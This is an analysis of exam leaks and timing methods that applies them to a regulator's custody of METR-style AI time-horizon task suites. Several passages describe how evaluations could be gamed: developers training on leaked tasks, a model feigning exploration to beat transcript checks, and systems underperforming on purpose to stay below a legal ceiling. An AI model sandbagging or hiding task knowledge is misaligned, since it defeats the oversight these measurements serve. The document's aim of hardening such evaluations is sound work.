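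The second leak also involved the GRE. By 2002, websites in Chinese and Korean were posting questions that candidates had memorised. *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (The Dartmouth, 2002) explains that the test reused questions and ran six days a week. ETS compared score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea, its GRE board chairwoman told CBS News. From October 2002, ETS replaced the computerised test in those places with a paper one, offered on just two dates that academic year. The change affected more than 55,000 candidates a year, and the GRE was not fully computerised there again until August 2011, according to Yun's *ETS offers taker-friendly revised GRE test* (2011). The comparison of countries was good evidence that many candidates had seen questions in advance, but it couldn't identify which candidates.

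The American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies specialist doctors, did identify individuals. In June 2010 it sanctioned 139 physicians for sharing or soliciting questions through Arora Board Review, a preparation course that encouraged doctors to send in the questions they remembered after an exam. ABIM (2010) announced that it had removed hundreds of questions from its pool and suspended some doctors' certification for up to five years. *Doctors Caught Cheating on ABIM Certification Exam* (Jones, 2010) reports that the board's evidence included "reams of emails" between the course's director and the doctors.

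One of the resulting lawsuits, *American Board of Internal Medicine v. Von Muller* (Chief Judge Joyner, 2012), involved a gastroenterologist who had paid $480 for questions and promised to supply more after the exam. As a result, ABIM withdrew 77 questions, staff in one department spent 131 hours investigating, and the committee that writes the exam held an extra meeting. ABIM's finance chief put the cost at $3,926 per question, which came to at least $196,300, the figure for 50 questions. The jury awarded ABIM $91,114.

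Administrators of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) have cancelled scores on statistical evidence. In early 2024, their routine checks found an unusual score pattern associated with Nepal. They invalidated the affected scores and told the candidates to take a validation exam, as USMLE explained in a public statement. The suspicion covered 832 medical graduates, according to MDedge's *Judge Won’t Overturn Invalidated USMLE Scores*. One of them asked a federal court to restore the scores while her discrimination case went ahead. Judge Christopher Cooper refused, mainly on grounds of public safety, and dismissed the case in January 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs had waived their claims by signing releases and had also failed to state a valid discrimination claim.

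The fifth leak came from inside the testing system. On 12 May 2026 India's National Testing Agency cancelled NEET-UG, its entrance exam for medical schools, after a candidate handed in a set of questions that matched the real ones. According to Singh's *NEET-UG 2026* (2026), investigators believe that three teachers who finalised the paper and translated it into Marathi had memorised it. The teachers worked in a secure room but went home every evening and taught private classes. According to Free Press Journal's *NEET UG 2026 Paper Leak*, the charges allege that the experts copied questions and exploited gaps in body searches and camera coverage. No court had ruled on the case when these accounts appeared.

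About 2.2 million candidates in India had to sit a new exam on 21 June after questions leaked. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tight security as India holds exam retest after leak scandal* reports that the authorities deployed more than 200,000 officials, restricted the messaging app Telegram and tracked the papers by GPS. According to Singh, only a private group of students had the leaked questions until a buyer typed them up and sold them on, and the leak might never have been discovered otherwise.

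### Limiting how many people see a question

The simplest defence is a larger pool. If 18 people each remember 20 questions from a test drawn at random from a pool of N questions, together they should collect a share of the pool equal to 1 − (1 − 20/N)^18. That is about 71% for a pool of 300, close to what Kaplan achieved, and about 11% for a pool of 3,000.

This calculation assumes that every question is used equally often, but an adaptive test tends to pick the question that will reveal most about a candidate of the estimated ability. Without a limit on how often each question can be used, it keeps choosing the same few highly informative questions and leaves much of the pool unused. Adding questions to the pool then helps little unless they are as informative as those few.

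The Sympson-Hetter method, which two researchers published in 1985, fixes this by sometimes refusing the software's choice. Test designers first simulate many candidates and record how often the software selects each question. They then give every question a probability of use once selected, so that:

share of candidates who see the question = share for whom the software selects it × probability of use once selected

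Suppose the designers want no more than 20% of candidates to see any question:

| Question | Software selects it for | Probability of use once selected | Candidates who see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.25 | 20% |
| B | 40% | 0.50 | 20% |
| C | 10% | 1.00 | 10% |

When the software selects question A, it uses the question with a probability of only one in four. Otherwise it moves to its next choice, so question C now comes up more often, perhaps for 32% of candidates. The designers run the simulation again, lower C's probability to 0.2/0.32, or about 0.63, and repeat until no question goes much above the limit.

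Even when an exam limits the share of candidates who see a question, the number who have seen it keeps growing for as long as the question stays in use. The Los Angeles Times' figures imply that about 105,000 people took the computerised GRE in 1994. With a 20% limit, a question left in the pool for a year could still reach about 21,000 of them. Exam boards therefore retire questions after a set period or number of uses, without waiting for evidence of a leak.

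Another option is to write several parallel forms of an exam, with the same mix of topics and difficulty. The paper GRE had new questions at each of its four sittings a year, so memorising the questions from one sitting didn't help anyone at the next. Parallel forms don't protect against people who see a form before the exam, as happened in India, but a spare form lets examiners hold a replacement exam quickly.

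None of these defences would stop a determined group. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a campaign group critical of ETS, quotes a document in which an ETS test designer warned that no amount of exposure control could prevent organised memorising. ETS nevertheless assured a New York State Senate committee in May 1994 that the test was secure because it used many pools at once. Motz called that assurance "ill-founded".

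### Detecting a leak

Exam boards can also look for questions that suddenly become easy. They compare candidates of similar ability, usually judged from the rest of the test, so that a stronger group doesn't cause a false alarm. Suppose 40% of candidates at one ability level used to answer a question correctly, and this month 208 out of 400 did, or 52%. The standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so the rise is almost five standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. A board that monitors 1,000 questions needs a strict cut-off, because about 23 of them would rise by two standard errors or more each month by chance.

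This works well for leaks that reach many people. If only five of the 400 candidates had seen the question, the success rate would rise by less than one percentage point, and the board would not notice. To detect such small leaks, the board has to look at individuals, such as candidates who answer hard questions correctly in a few seconds or who share an improbable number of wrong answers.

Seeded questions can reveal who leaked the material. A board gives different people versions of a question that differ in an unimportant detail, such as a name or a number. If one version turns up on a website, the board knows who had it. The differences must be subtle enough to survive copying and must not affect difficulty.

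Even good detection may not prove a case against a particular person. In January 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for another doctor whom ABIM had sued over the same review course. Bloomberg Law's *Medical Board’s Loss Upheld in Test-Question Copyright Appeal* (2026) reports that ABIM hadn't shown that he had access to its earlier questions and copied them in his emails.

### Which defences work for AI tasks

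Kaplan needed 18 people and six weeks to reconstruct most of a pool of short questions. An AI developer that hosts its own model could log the whole suite in one evaluation, so limiting the share of candidates who see a question makes little sense for AI tasks. Resting a task and reusing it later doesn't help either, because the developer can keep its logs long after a human candidate would have forgotten the question.

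The custodian should instead track exposure separately for each firm. Once a task has run on a developer's computers, the custodian should assume that the developer knows it, but could still use it to measure other firms. With five firms, each task could be used for five measurements instead of one. This works only if the firms don't share tasks. Rivals usually have little reason to help each other, but a ceiling that applies to all of them would give them a common interest in defeating the test.

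A larger pool would help if the custodian used only part of it each time, but each measurement would be less precise. Testing a system on a random half of the tasks makes the standard error of its log horizon about 1.4 times larger. The upper end of the confidence interval that Cotra reported for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 times the lower end, and with half the tasks it would be roughly 35 times. Exam boards can afford large pools because their questions are short. A week-long agent task costs much more to replace than ABIM's $3,926 question, so the custodian will have fewer spare tasks.

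Detecting leaked tasks from success rates is also much harder with a handful of firms. Suppose a system attempts a task six times and should succeed half the time. By chance, it will succeed on all six attempts one time in 64, so the custodian should expect one false alarm in a suite of 64 such tasks. Real results are even less informative, because a system's attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

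Comparing groups of tasks is only slightly better. If a system solves 65% of 40 older tasks and 50% of 40 new ones of similar length, the 15-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. The custodian would need around 85 tasks in each group for the same gap to reach two standard errors. Exam boards look mainly for questions that have become easier. Under a legal ceiling, the custodian would also have to look for tasks on which a system does suspiciously badly.

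Unlike an exam, an AI evaluation produces a record of every step the system took. A candidate's answer sheet shows only whether an answer was right, but an agent's transcript may show signs that it had seen the task before, such as editing the correct file before looking for the fault or using a name that appears nowhere in its instructions. The custodian can check such cases by hand, but the check would miss a model that had learned to explore first for show, and it depends on an unaltered transcript.

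Seeding works even better for AI tasks than for exam questions, since a long task has room for many unimportant details. With four details and five possible values for each, the custodian can make 625 versions of one task, enough to give every firm and contractor its own. If a firm's model later fills in the details of a version that went to someone else, the custodian learns that the task leaked and where the leak probably came from. A model that can't recall the details may still have trained on the task, because models don't memorise everything in their training data. A developer trying to cheat could also change the details before training.

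A regulator's biggest advantage over an exam board is that it could search the training data. Nobody can inspect a doctor's memory, so ABIM had to rely on emails. To protect both sides' secrets, the custodian could convert short passages of its tasks into hashes, which are codes that are hard to turn back into the original text. The firm would do the same with its training data, and a program would look for matches. The custodian would have to leave out common code that both sides could have taken from public sources.

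But a hash matches only identical text, so the search would miss a paraphrase or a new exercise modelled on the task. The firm also decides which data to submit, and a firm that deliberately trained on the tasks would leave those files out. The search would be more reliable if government evaluators worked inside the company, as the draft SAFE AI Act proposes. Without such access, it would mostly detect accidental contamination, which is still worth finding.

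The custodian also has to guard against leaks by its own staff and contractors. India's Central Bureau of Investigation criticised the testing agency for letting subject experts see the final question papers, according to Hindustan Times' *CBI flags lapses at NTA, suggests key measures on NEET-UG paper leak* (2026). Baseliners pose a similar risk to a task suite, because they may spend days on a task and, as skilled engineers, may well also write training exercises for AI companies. The custodian can limit the damage by showing each person only a few tasks without revealing which will count, and could add some tasks it never intends to use. Few people would then know enough to help a firm much, although whoever runs the evaluations would still see the whole suite.

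ETS's experience is also a reason not to take a custodian's security assurances on trust. A custodian could publish how many times it has used each task, and on whose computers, without describing the tasks. It could also hire outsiders to try to steal them. Kaplan tested ETS's security this way uninvited, and Motz wrote that nobody could reasonably have objected if it had simply told ETS about the problem. The publicity campaign that followed might have made Kaplan's copying unfair.

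### Cancelling a measurement

For a regulator that finds evidence of a leak, the USMLE is a better model than ABIM's lawsuits. The USMLE invalidated scores it no longer trusted and offered another exam, whereas ABIM had to prove in court that particular doctors had copied its questions. Like the USMLE, a regulator should be able to cancel a measured horizon because the firm probably had access to the tasks. It shouldn't have to prove that the firm did anything wrong, since an outsider or a former baseliner might have leaked them.

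Regulators would need a rule for the period between cancelling a measurement and getting a new result. If a firm could keep selling its system during that time, it might gain from a leak that cancelled an unfavourable measurement. If it had to withdraw the system, a rival could damage the firm by leaking the tasks. A reasonable rule would be to keep the legal status the system had before the cancelled measurement and set a short deadline for repeating it. A system not yet on sale would have to wait for the new result.

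This only works if the custodian has a reserve set of tasks ready, with human completion times already measured. India needed 40 days to hold its replacement exam, which only required new questions with known answers. A custodian that had to start writing and timing week-long tasks after a leak would take far longer, and the regulator would be under pressure to rely on the compromised result in the meantime.

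## How are human completion times established, and how far can they be trusted?

A custodian can't use a spare set of tasks until it knows how long each one takes a person. METR's procedure for measuring this is the natural starting point for a regulator, and METR has been fairly open about its errors. The human times are good enough to show how quickly AI systems are improving, but not yet to settle whether a particular system is just over a legal threshold.

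### How METR times people

The 170 tasks in the original suite came from three collections, and Kwa and colleagues explain that METR timed people differently on each. The largest, HCAST, supplied 97 tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours. For these, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and had a target score to reach. According to METR, they generally had the same instructions as the agents and were told to finish as quickly as possible. METR recorded their screens and audio and reviewed the recordings for cheating, including use of AI tools. It paid them for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other participants.

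In RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, people had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could. METR then rated each problem as eight hours long and set the pass mark for AI systems at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The remaining 66 tasks take only seconds, and METR's own staff did them in a web app built for precise timing.

The 2025 paper used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Nearly all of those hours went on HCAST and RE-Bench, where 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR discarded the failures. It averages the successful times with a geometric mean because a few people take far longer than the rest, and the logarithms of the times roughly follow a bell curve. The geometric mean also predicted the models' success better than the ordinary mean did. METR (2026) estimates that using the ordinary mean would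 have raised the average times by about 25%.

If nobody succeeds at a task, or nobody attempts it, a METR researcher estimates the time, sometimes with an expert's help. The estimate can draw on evidence such as how long a colleague took when checking that the task worked, and how long people needed for similar tasks. METR relied on estimates for 21 tasks in the original suite. In the January 2026 suite, 29% of the 228 tasks rest on expert values, including most of the longest ones. So the custodian would have the weakest evidence on long tasks, where a threshold is likely to be.

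### How much does one timing tell you?

A single timing is a rough guide to a task's length. METR (2026) compared the times of people who had succeeded at the same task and found that about 80% of attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. An 8-hour task could easily take someone 3 hours or 20. Estimates are less accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of four of the true length.

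Averaging several attempts makes a completion time more reliable. METR put the standard deviation of the logarithm of one person's time at 0.78, so with n successful attempts, 80% of averages should fall within a factor of exp(1.28 × 0.78/√n) of the true time. For estimated times, the standard deviation is 1.05.

| Source of the human time | 80% of values fall within a factor of |
|---|---|
| Estimate, no successful attempt | 3.8 |
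| 1 successful attempt | 2.7 |
| 3 successful attempts | 1.8 |
| 5 successful attempts | 1.6 |
| 20 successful attempts | 1.25 |

These errors matter less for the time horizon than the table suggests, because overestimates for some tasks often offset underestimates for others. METR's curve fitting treats every human time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons, which widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. The author, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, used AI to write nearly all the code, but the code is public, so others can check it.

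At the top of the range, however, random errors in the human times do not cancel. The tasks with the longest recorded times include some that really are long and some shorter ones that had a slow baseliner or a pessimistic estimate. A system that solves one of the shorter ones gets credit for a long task, which inflates its horizon. METR tried to measure this inflation by adding extra noise to the human times, seeing how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, which would move the model from above a 10-hour threshold to below it.

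I would not want a court to rely on that correction, and METR doesn't rely on it either. For the leading models, METR could not rule out any reduction in time horizon between zero and 60%. A simpler check, which treated every task rated above eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

### What happens to the people who fail?

METR discarded failed attempts partly because estimating how the chance of success rises with time spent would take many more attempts per task. It also thought that many of the failures were poor evidence of how hard the task was for an AI system, since some people lacked the right expertise and others seemed to get bored or interrupted. The pay scheme also encouraged failure, because a baseliner who was stuck could earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on to a more promising task.

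Using the same method as for AI models, Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the human baseliners, even though METR was willing to pay the baseliners for eight hours per task. The paper calls the figure artificially low, which is probably right, but a firm's lawyers would certainly ask about it.

Discarding failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose three people attempt a task. Two finish, in 3 and 5 hours, and the third works for 8 hours without finishing. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3.9 hours. But the third attempt is evidence that the task can take more than 8 hours, and counting it as only 8 would raise the mean to 4.9 hours. The bias is largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. A time limit has a similar effect. If a task takes a typical professional 12 hours and METR pays for only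 8, only unusually fast people will finish and have their times counted.

Ignoring failed attempts makes human completion times too short, which shortens AI horizons and so favours a firm trying to stay below a ceiling. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Correcting for noise lowers the strongest model's horizon by a similar amount, so the two errors might roughly cancel for that model, but the size of the noise correction is too uncertain for a regulator to assume this.

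### Whose time is it?

Who is timed can matter more than any of this. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real problems from METR's software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. On one problem, a maintainer took 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both solutions were perfect. On another, the maintainer took 20 minutes and the contractor 113, and the contractor's solution needed changes before METR could use it.

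AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. This is a reason to use people who are new to the project, as an AI system usually is. But it also means that a 10-hour threshold based on contractors could correspond to between 33 minutes and 2 hours of a maintainer's time. Both kinds of times are valid, so a statute that refers only to "a skilled professional" would let the firm and the regulator each choose whichever suited them.

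Unfamiliarity also affects short tasks. METR staff watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may help explain why, in Nguyen and Fithian's refit of METR's data, tasks become hardly any harder for AI systems as the human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, which is reassuring for thresholds measured in hours.

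Even among contractors, completion times differ a great deal from person to person. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people, which could occur if a custodian's whole group of baseliners were unusually quick or slow. Such an error would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. A measured horizon of 27 hours could then mean anything from 12 to 62 hours, and a 40-hour threshold lies well inside that range. Hiring more people from the same group wouldn't help, because they would share the error.

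A subtler problem arises if stronger people tend to take the harder tasks, because measured time horizons would then grow too slowly. METR's baseliners had some choice over what they attempted, so this could happen even if nobody planned it. Suppose the human times are right for 1-hour tasks, but the people who attempt 16-hour tasks are so good that they finish in 8 hours. If a system's true horizon grew from 1 hour to 16, it would have doubled four times, but METR would measure only three doublings. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the public data and asked METR for the data needed.

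### AI tools in the baseliners' hands

People who use AI while being timed will usually finish sooner, by an amount that depends on the AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, a task very similar to one of the RE-Bench problems. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

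This is only a pilot on one task, but the gap is between two AI assistants, and the gap between having one and having none could be larger. If the custodian let baseliners use the latest tools, human times would shrink whenever the tools improved. A new system might then be far more capable than the last one and still have about the same measured horizon, because the people it was compared with had become faster too.

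METR let RE-Bench's baseliners use AI tools and acknowledges that this may have made their scores too high. Those scores set the pass mark, so inflated scores would make AI systems look weaker. For HCAST, METR excluded attempts that used disallowed AI tools. This is the better rule for a legal test, but it gets harder to follow each year. Baseliners who use AI every day at work may be slower without it than a similar group was in 2024, and the custodian may struggle to recruit professionals willing to work without it for a week.

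### Why the trend survives

METR's best-known finding is about the speed of progress, and errors in the human times do much less damage to it. Suppose every human time, and therefore every measured horizon, is too long by the same factor c. If the true horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every D months, then after m months:

log₂(measured horizon) = log₂(c · h₀) + m/D

The slope of the line is 1/D whatever the value of c, so the error only shifts the date on which the line reaches a given horizon, by D · log₂(c) months. For a doubling time of 3.6 months and an error factor of 2.3, the shift is about 4.3 months. That is tolerable in a forecast, but not when it leads to a ban on selling a firm's system.

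The trend also covers a more than 3,000-fold range, from about 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3, so an error of a factor of 2.3 is small by comparison. METR notes that it hardly matters for the trend whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong post, gives an even more extreme example. It uses a different definition of the horizon, based on where a model's success curve crosses that of the human baseliners. The post estimates that if better-motivated people did about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes instead of 444 billion, but the estimated date for matching people would move only from early to late 2026.

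An error that grows with task length, such as the one caused by stronger people taking harder tasks, changes the slope of the trend. METR argues that the effect should be small because the tasks span such a wide range of lengths. But METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so consistently misjudging their length could distort the apparent acceleration of progress in 2025.

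A law could get some of the trend's robustness by setting its limit relative to a reference model. For instance, it could cover any system whose horizon is more than four times that of a named older model on the same tasks. An error that multiplies every human time by the same amount would then cancel out. However, legislators could no longer interpret the limit directly as a number of hours, and errors that grow with task length would remain. I think a relative limit would still be worth including as a check on a threshold in hours, especially in a rule that limits how fast capabilities grow.

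### What a legal protocol would have to fix in advance

Many choices about how to time people have no correct answer. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial spreadsheets, reports no human pass rate because the rate would depend on how experienced the people were, how long they had, and whether anyone reviewed their work before grading, and none of these has a standard setting. Researchers can reasonably publish only estimates of how long each task would take. A regulator that needs a binding number has to choose the settings, and should do so before it knows which firm the choice will help.

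Published reporting standards are a useful starting point for legal requirements. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks for the resources they had, their results, and any differences between the human and AI tests. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and describe how it obtained expert judgments or another reference point. But these rules cover only disclosure, so a developer that timed one person and said so would meet the requirement to state the number of participants. A law would need to add minimum standards.

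The most important requirement is a definition of the reference person. It could be a professional with three to eight years' experience in the relevant field who has never worked on the project and who passes a screening test that stays the same from year to year. Within each field, the custodian should assign people to tasks at random, so that the strongest don't end up with the hardest tasks. Tasks that need a rare specialism leave little room for random assignment, so the custodian might do better to leave them out. A firm subject to a time-horizon ceiling has an incentive to bring in its best engineers to show that a 10-hour task takes 4 hours. Defining the reference person in advance would make that evidence irrelevant.

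Random errors in human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, so twenty attempts per task would not be worth the expense. Three successful attempts would be a reasonable minimum, mostly because a firm will challenge individual tasks and a single timing is hard to defend. Barring tasks with only estimated times from counting towards a binding result would be better still, though it would have left METR's January 2026 suite with only five tasks of eight hours or more.

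For failed attempts, the custodian should record how long the person worked and treat their completion time as longer than that. This is a standard approach in medical trials where some patients are still alive when the study ends. Some failures are irrelevant, such as those caused by a computer crash. A reviewer who doesn't know how any AI system did on the task should decide which failures to exclude, using the recording and a list of reasons written in advance. The custodian should also pay by the hour, so that nobody earns more by giving up, and set the time limit at several times the task's expected length.

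To keep the timings free of AI help, baseliners would need to work on the custodian's machines, with recorded screens and restricted internet access. They would still need ordinary documentation, and the AI system should have access to the same material. The rules should also define AI help, since search engines and code editors now have AI features built in.

The custodian should set the human times before it tests any system and not change them until it replaces the form. METR reported that it revised the human time estimates for 26 tasks when it updated its suite in January 2026. Those revisions may all have been improvements, but a firm that had just failed a test would find it hard to believe that such a change was unrelated to its result.

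Finally, other people need to be able to check the records. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger baseliners had taken harder tasks because the necessary data weren't public. A custodian could publish a line for every attempt without revealing any tasks. Each line would give codes for the person and the task, the person's experience and screening score, the time spent, the outcome, and the reason for any exclusion. The screen recordings would have to stay secret because they show the tasks, but an independent auditor could watch a random sample.

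## What would week-long and month-long tasks cost, and could they be built in time?

Time is probably a bigger problem than money. Writing a full set of month-long tasks and timing people on them would cost roughly $10 million, which a national regulator could afford. But the work would take many months, and by the time it was finished, the tasks might be too easy to measure the leading AI systems.

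### The bill

Most of the money goes on the baseliners' pay. Let n be the number of tasks, k the number of successful attempts the custodian wants for each, h the hours an attempt takes, w the hourly pay and s the share of attempts that succeed. Then:

total pay = n × k × h × w / s

With 60 tasks, four successful attempts at each and pay of $100 an hour, the total cost would be $960,000 for 40-hour tasks (a working week) and about $4 million for 167-hour tasks (a working month) if every attempt succeeded. In the longer collections behind METR's 2025 paper, about half of the attempts failed, which would double both figures. Doubling assumes that failed attempts last about as long as successful ones. If the time limit is generous and failed attempts run twice as long, the total is three times the figure without failures.

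Real rates of pay vary widely around $100. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that METR cut its pay for programmers from $150 to $50 an hour in its experiments on AI tools. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over $1 million, which implies more than $310 an hour. For 60 tasks with four successes each, when half of all attempts fail, the totals are:

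| Hourly pay | 40-hour tasks | 167-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1.0 million | $4.0 million |
| $100 | $1.9 million | $8.0 million |
| $150 | $2.9 million | $12.0 million |
| $310 | $6.0 million | $24.8 million |

A real form would also need shorter tasks. If the custodian spread the 60 tasks evenly over lengths of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 167 hours, pay at $100 an hour would fall from $8 million to about $3 million. The twelve month-long tasks would still account for more than half of the lower total.

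Writing the tasks costs less than timing them. Someone who contributed a 20-hour task to METR said that making it took less than 20 hours, with most of the effort going into METR's required format and into recruiting and managing a tester. The going rate was a couple of thousand dollars. If writing a month-long task takes a month and checking it takes another, that adds $2 million to the $8 million. The added cost could easily be higher, because the scoring program has to accept every correct way of doing a month's work, and OpenAI's audits found many faulty scoring programs on far shorter tasks.

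The custodian also pays for computing each time it measures a system. Running each of 60 tasks six times takes 360 runs, so at $1,000 a run (a guess) each measurement would cost $360,000. Cutting this spending risks understating a system's time horizon, because the system may run out of its computing budget partway through a task.

On these assumptions, one month-long task costs about $167,000, more than 40 times what ABIM said it spent on an exam question. GPQA, a whole set of graduate-level science questions, cost around $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024, according to the LessWrong post. A $10 million form that measured ten systems would cost $1 million per system, or $2 million with the spare form that a custodian needs in case of a leak. That isn't unusual for a licensing cost. The US Food and Drug Administration charged about $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025 to review one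 new-drug application with clinical data.

### Finding the people

If half of all attempts fail, getting four successes on each of sixty tasks takes about 480 attempts, whatever the tasks' length. For month-long tasks, that is about 80,000 hours of work, roughly 32 times the human time that went into METR's 2025 paper. To limit leaks, the custodian would want each person to see only one or two tasks, so it would have to recruit 240 to 480 skilled professionals who are free for a month or two.

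A regulator would also have to find people willing to work that long without AI. METR's first experiment on AI tools, with data from early 2025, found that the tools slowed experienced programmers by 20%. When METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any of the work without AI. Becker and colleagues think these refusals and the lower pay changed who took part so much that the results are an unreliable guide to the effect of AI tools.

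A custodian would also struggle to find people willing to work without AI for a whole month, and those who agreed might not be typical. People who lose the most speed without AI have the strongest reason to refuse. If they do, the measured human times will be too short, and so will the horizons. If the custodian let people use AI, it might not know how many hours a task had taken. METR couldn't reliably measure the time developers spent on each task when they ran several AI agents at once.

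### How long does a suite last?

If horizons double every D months and the leading system's horizon is now h, the time until it reaches a length M is D × log₂(M/h). A suite whose longest tasks are eight times the current horizon therefore lasts three doublings, or about 11 months at the pace of 3.6 months that METR measured in November 2026. The answer depends heavily on the pace:

| Doubling time | From 27 to 167 hours | Suite with tasks 8 times the current horizon |
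|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's January 2026 suite, trend since 2024) | 7.7 months | 8.8 months |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 9.5 months | 10.8 months |
| 7 months (METR's first paper, trend since 2019) | 18.4 months | 21 months |

The first row comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which reports a doubling time of 109 days for the same trend on the older suite.

These lifetimes are overestimates, because a suite becomes unreliable before AI time horizons reach the length of its longest tasks. METR stopped trusting results above 16 hours, although one of its collections had tasks of up to 30 hours. If a suite is reliable only up to half the length of its longest tasks, its lifetime is one doubling time shorter.

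METR's record is the best evidence on how quickly an experienced team can build harder tasks as models improve. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR released its second suite in late January 2026 because the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken contractors 8 hours or less. Three weeks later it added a result for Claude Opus 4.6, which had nearly exhausted the new suite, and on 8 May it posted its 16-hour warning. It published results on harder tasks on 20 November. For more than six months, the best-known evaluator of time horizons had no reliable public measurement at the top of the scale, and a regulator relying on it could not have enforced a 24-hour threshold.

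METR's releases came about ten months apart, in March 2025, January 2026 and November 2026, and it could use estimated times where it lacked timings. Suppose a custodian needed only six months to build month-long tasks, with three months to write and debug them and three to time people. Timing would take three months because replacements for people who fail can start only after the failures. Over those six months, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 86 hours. A suite with 167-hour tasks would then have three and a half months left before systems reached its longest tasks. If it was reliable only up to half that length, about 84 hours, it would already be out of date when it was finished.

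Longer tasks don't solve the problem either. For a suite to last a year after a nine-month build, its longest tasks would have to take a person about 1,540 hours, or nine working months. Timing someone on one of those tasks would take the whole build period, leaving no time to write it.

Time horizons could also start growing faster while the custodian is building the tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the firm was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 times when METR included other laboratories' models. The doubling time of 3.6 months may already reflect much of this speed-up, so simply halving it would be wrong. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration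 over the next year. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, time horizons would grow from 27 hours to a working month in under five months.

The custodian can't rely on a forecaster to choose task lengths either. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she thought it would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, on a different set of tasks. Someone who built a suite in March to match her newer guess would have spent a lot of money on tasks too long to be much use yet.

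### Building for the threshold

A regulator that tries to measure the strongest system as it improves will always be behind. A law with a fixed threshold is much easier to support, because the custodian needs precise measurements only near the threshold. If the threshold is 40 hours, it doesn't matter whether a system has a horizon of 300 hours or 3,000. The custodian would still have to replace tasks that firms had seen, but the replacements wouldn't have to be longer each time.

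The custodian can also save money by using tasks shorter than the threshold. With the slope from the earlier example (b = 0.6), a system with a 40-hour horizon succeeds at about 77% of 10-hour tasks. The statistical information in one attempt is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so an attempt at a 10-hour task gives about 71% as much information about the system's log-odds of success as an attempt at a 40-hour task, and timing people on it costs a quarter as much. The custodian couldn't use only 10-hour tasks, because the measured horizon would then depend entirely on how the custodian extended the curve. But a form with tasks from 10 to 160 hours, and relatively few of the longest ones, would be a reasonable compromise.

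Legislators would have difficulty choosing a threshold that systems haven't already passed. At the November pace, public models would go from 27 to 40 hours in two months, before most legislatures could hold a hearing. A 40-hour threshold might still make sense as a trigger for reporting duties that every leading system should meet. A ban meant to stop future systems would need a threshold of at least several working months, and the custodian would again have to build tasks of that length.

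Limits on how fast capabilities grow, like those in the draft SAFE AI Act, have the same problem, because applying them requires measuring the strongest system's current horizon. The law could treat any system that succeeds at more than half of the longest tasks as over the limit until the custodian has longer ones. A firm would object, fairly, that this replaces measurement with a presumption, but without such a rule the most capable systems would go unregulated whenever the suite lacked long enough tasks.

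### What METR did for its newest tasks

METR's November 2026 update is the closest thing to a trial run for a regulator, and METR did not time people on every task. Newsroom America reports that the update added tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than those in the original suite, as well as some more open-ended ones.

Kinniment and colleagues also report in the update that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. This makes it harder to build more difficult tasks by the old method. Once systems regularly pass a mark set at human performance, the custodian needs either longer tasks or more skilled people, and using more skilled people would change what an hour means throughout the statute.

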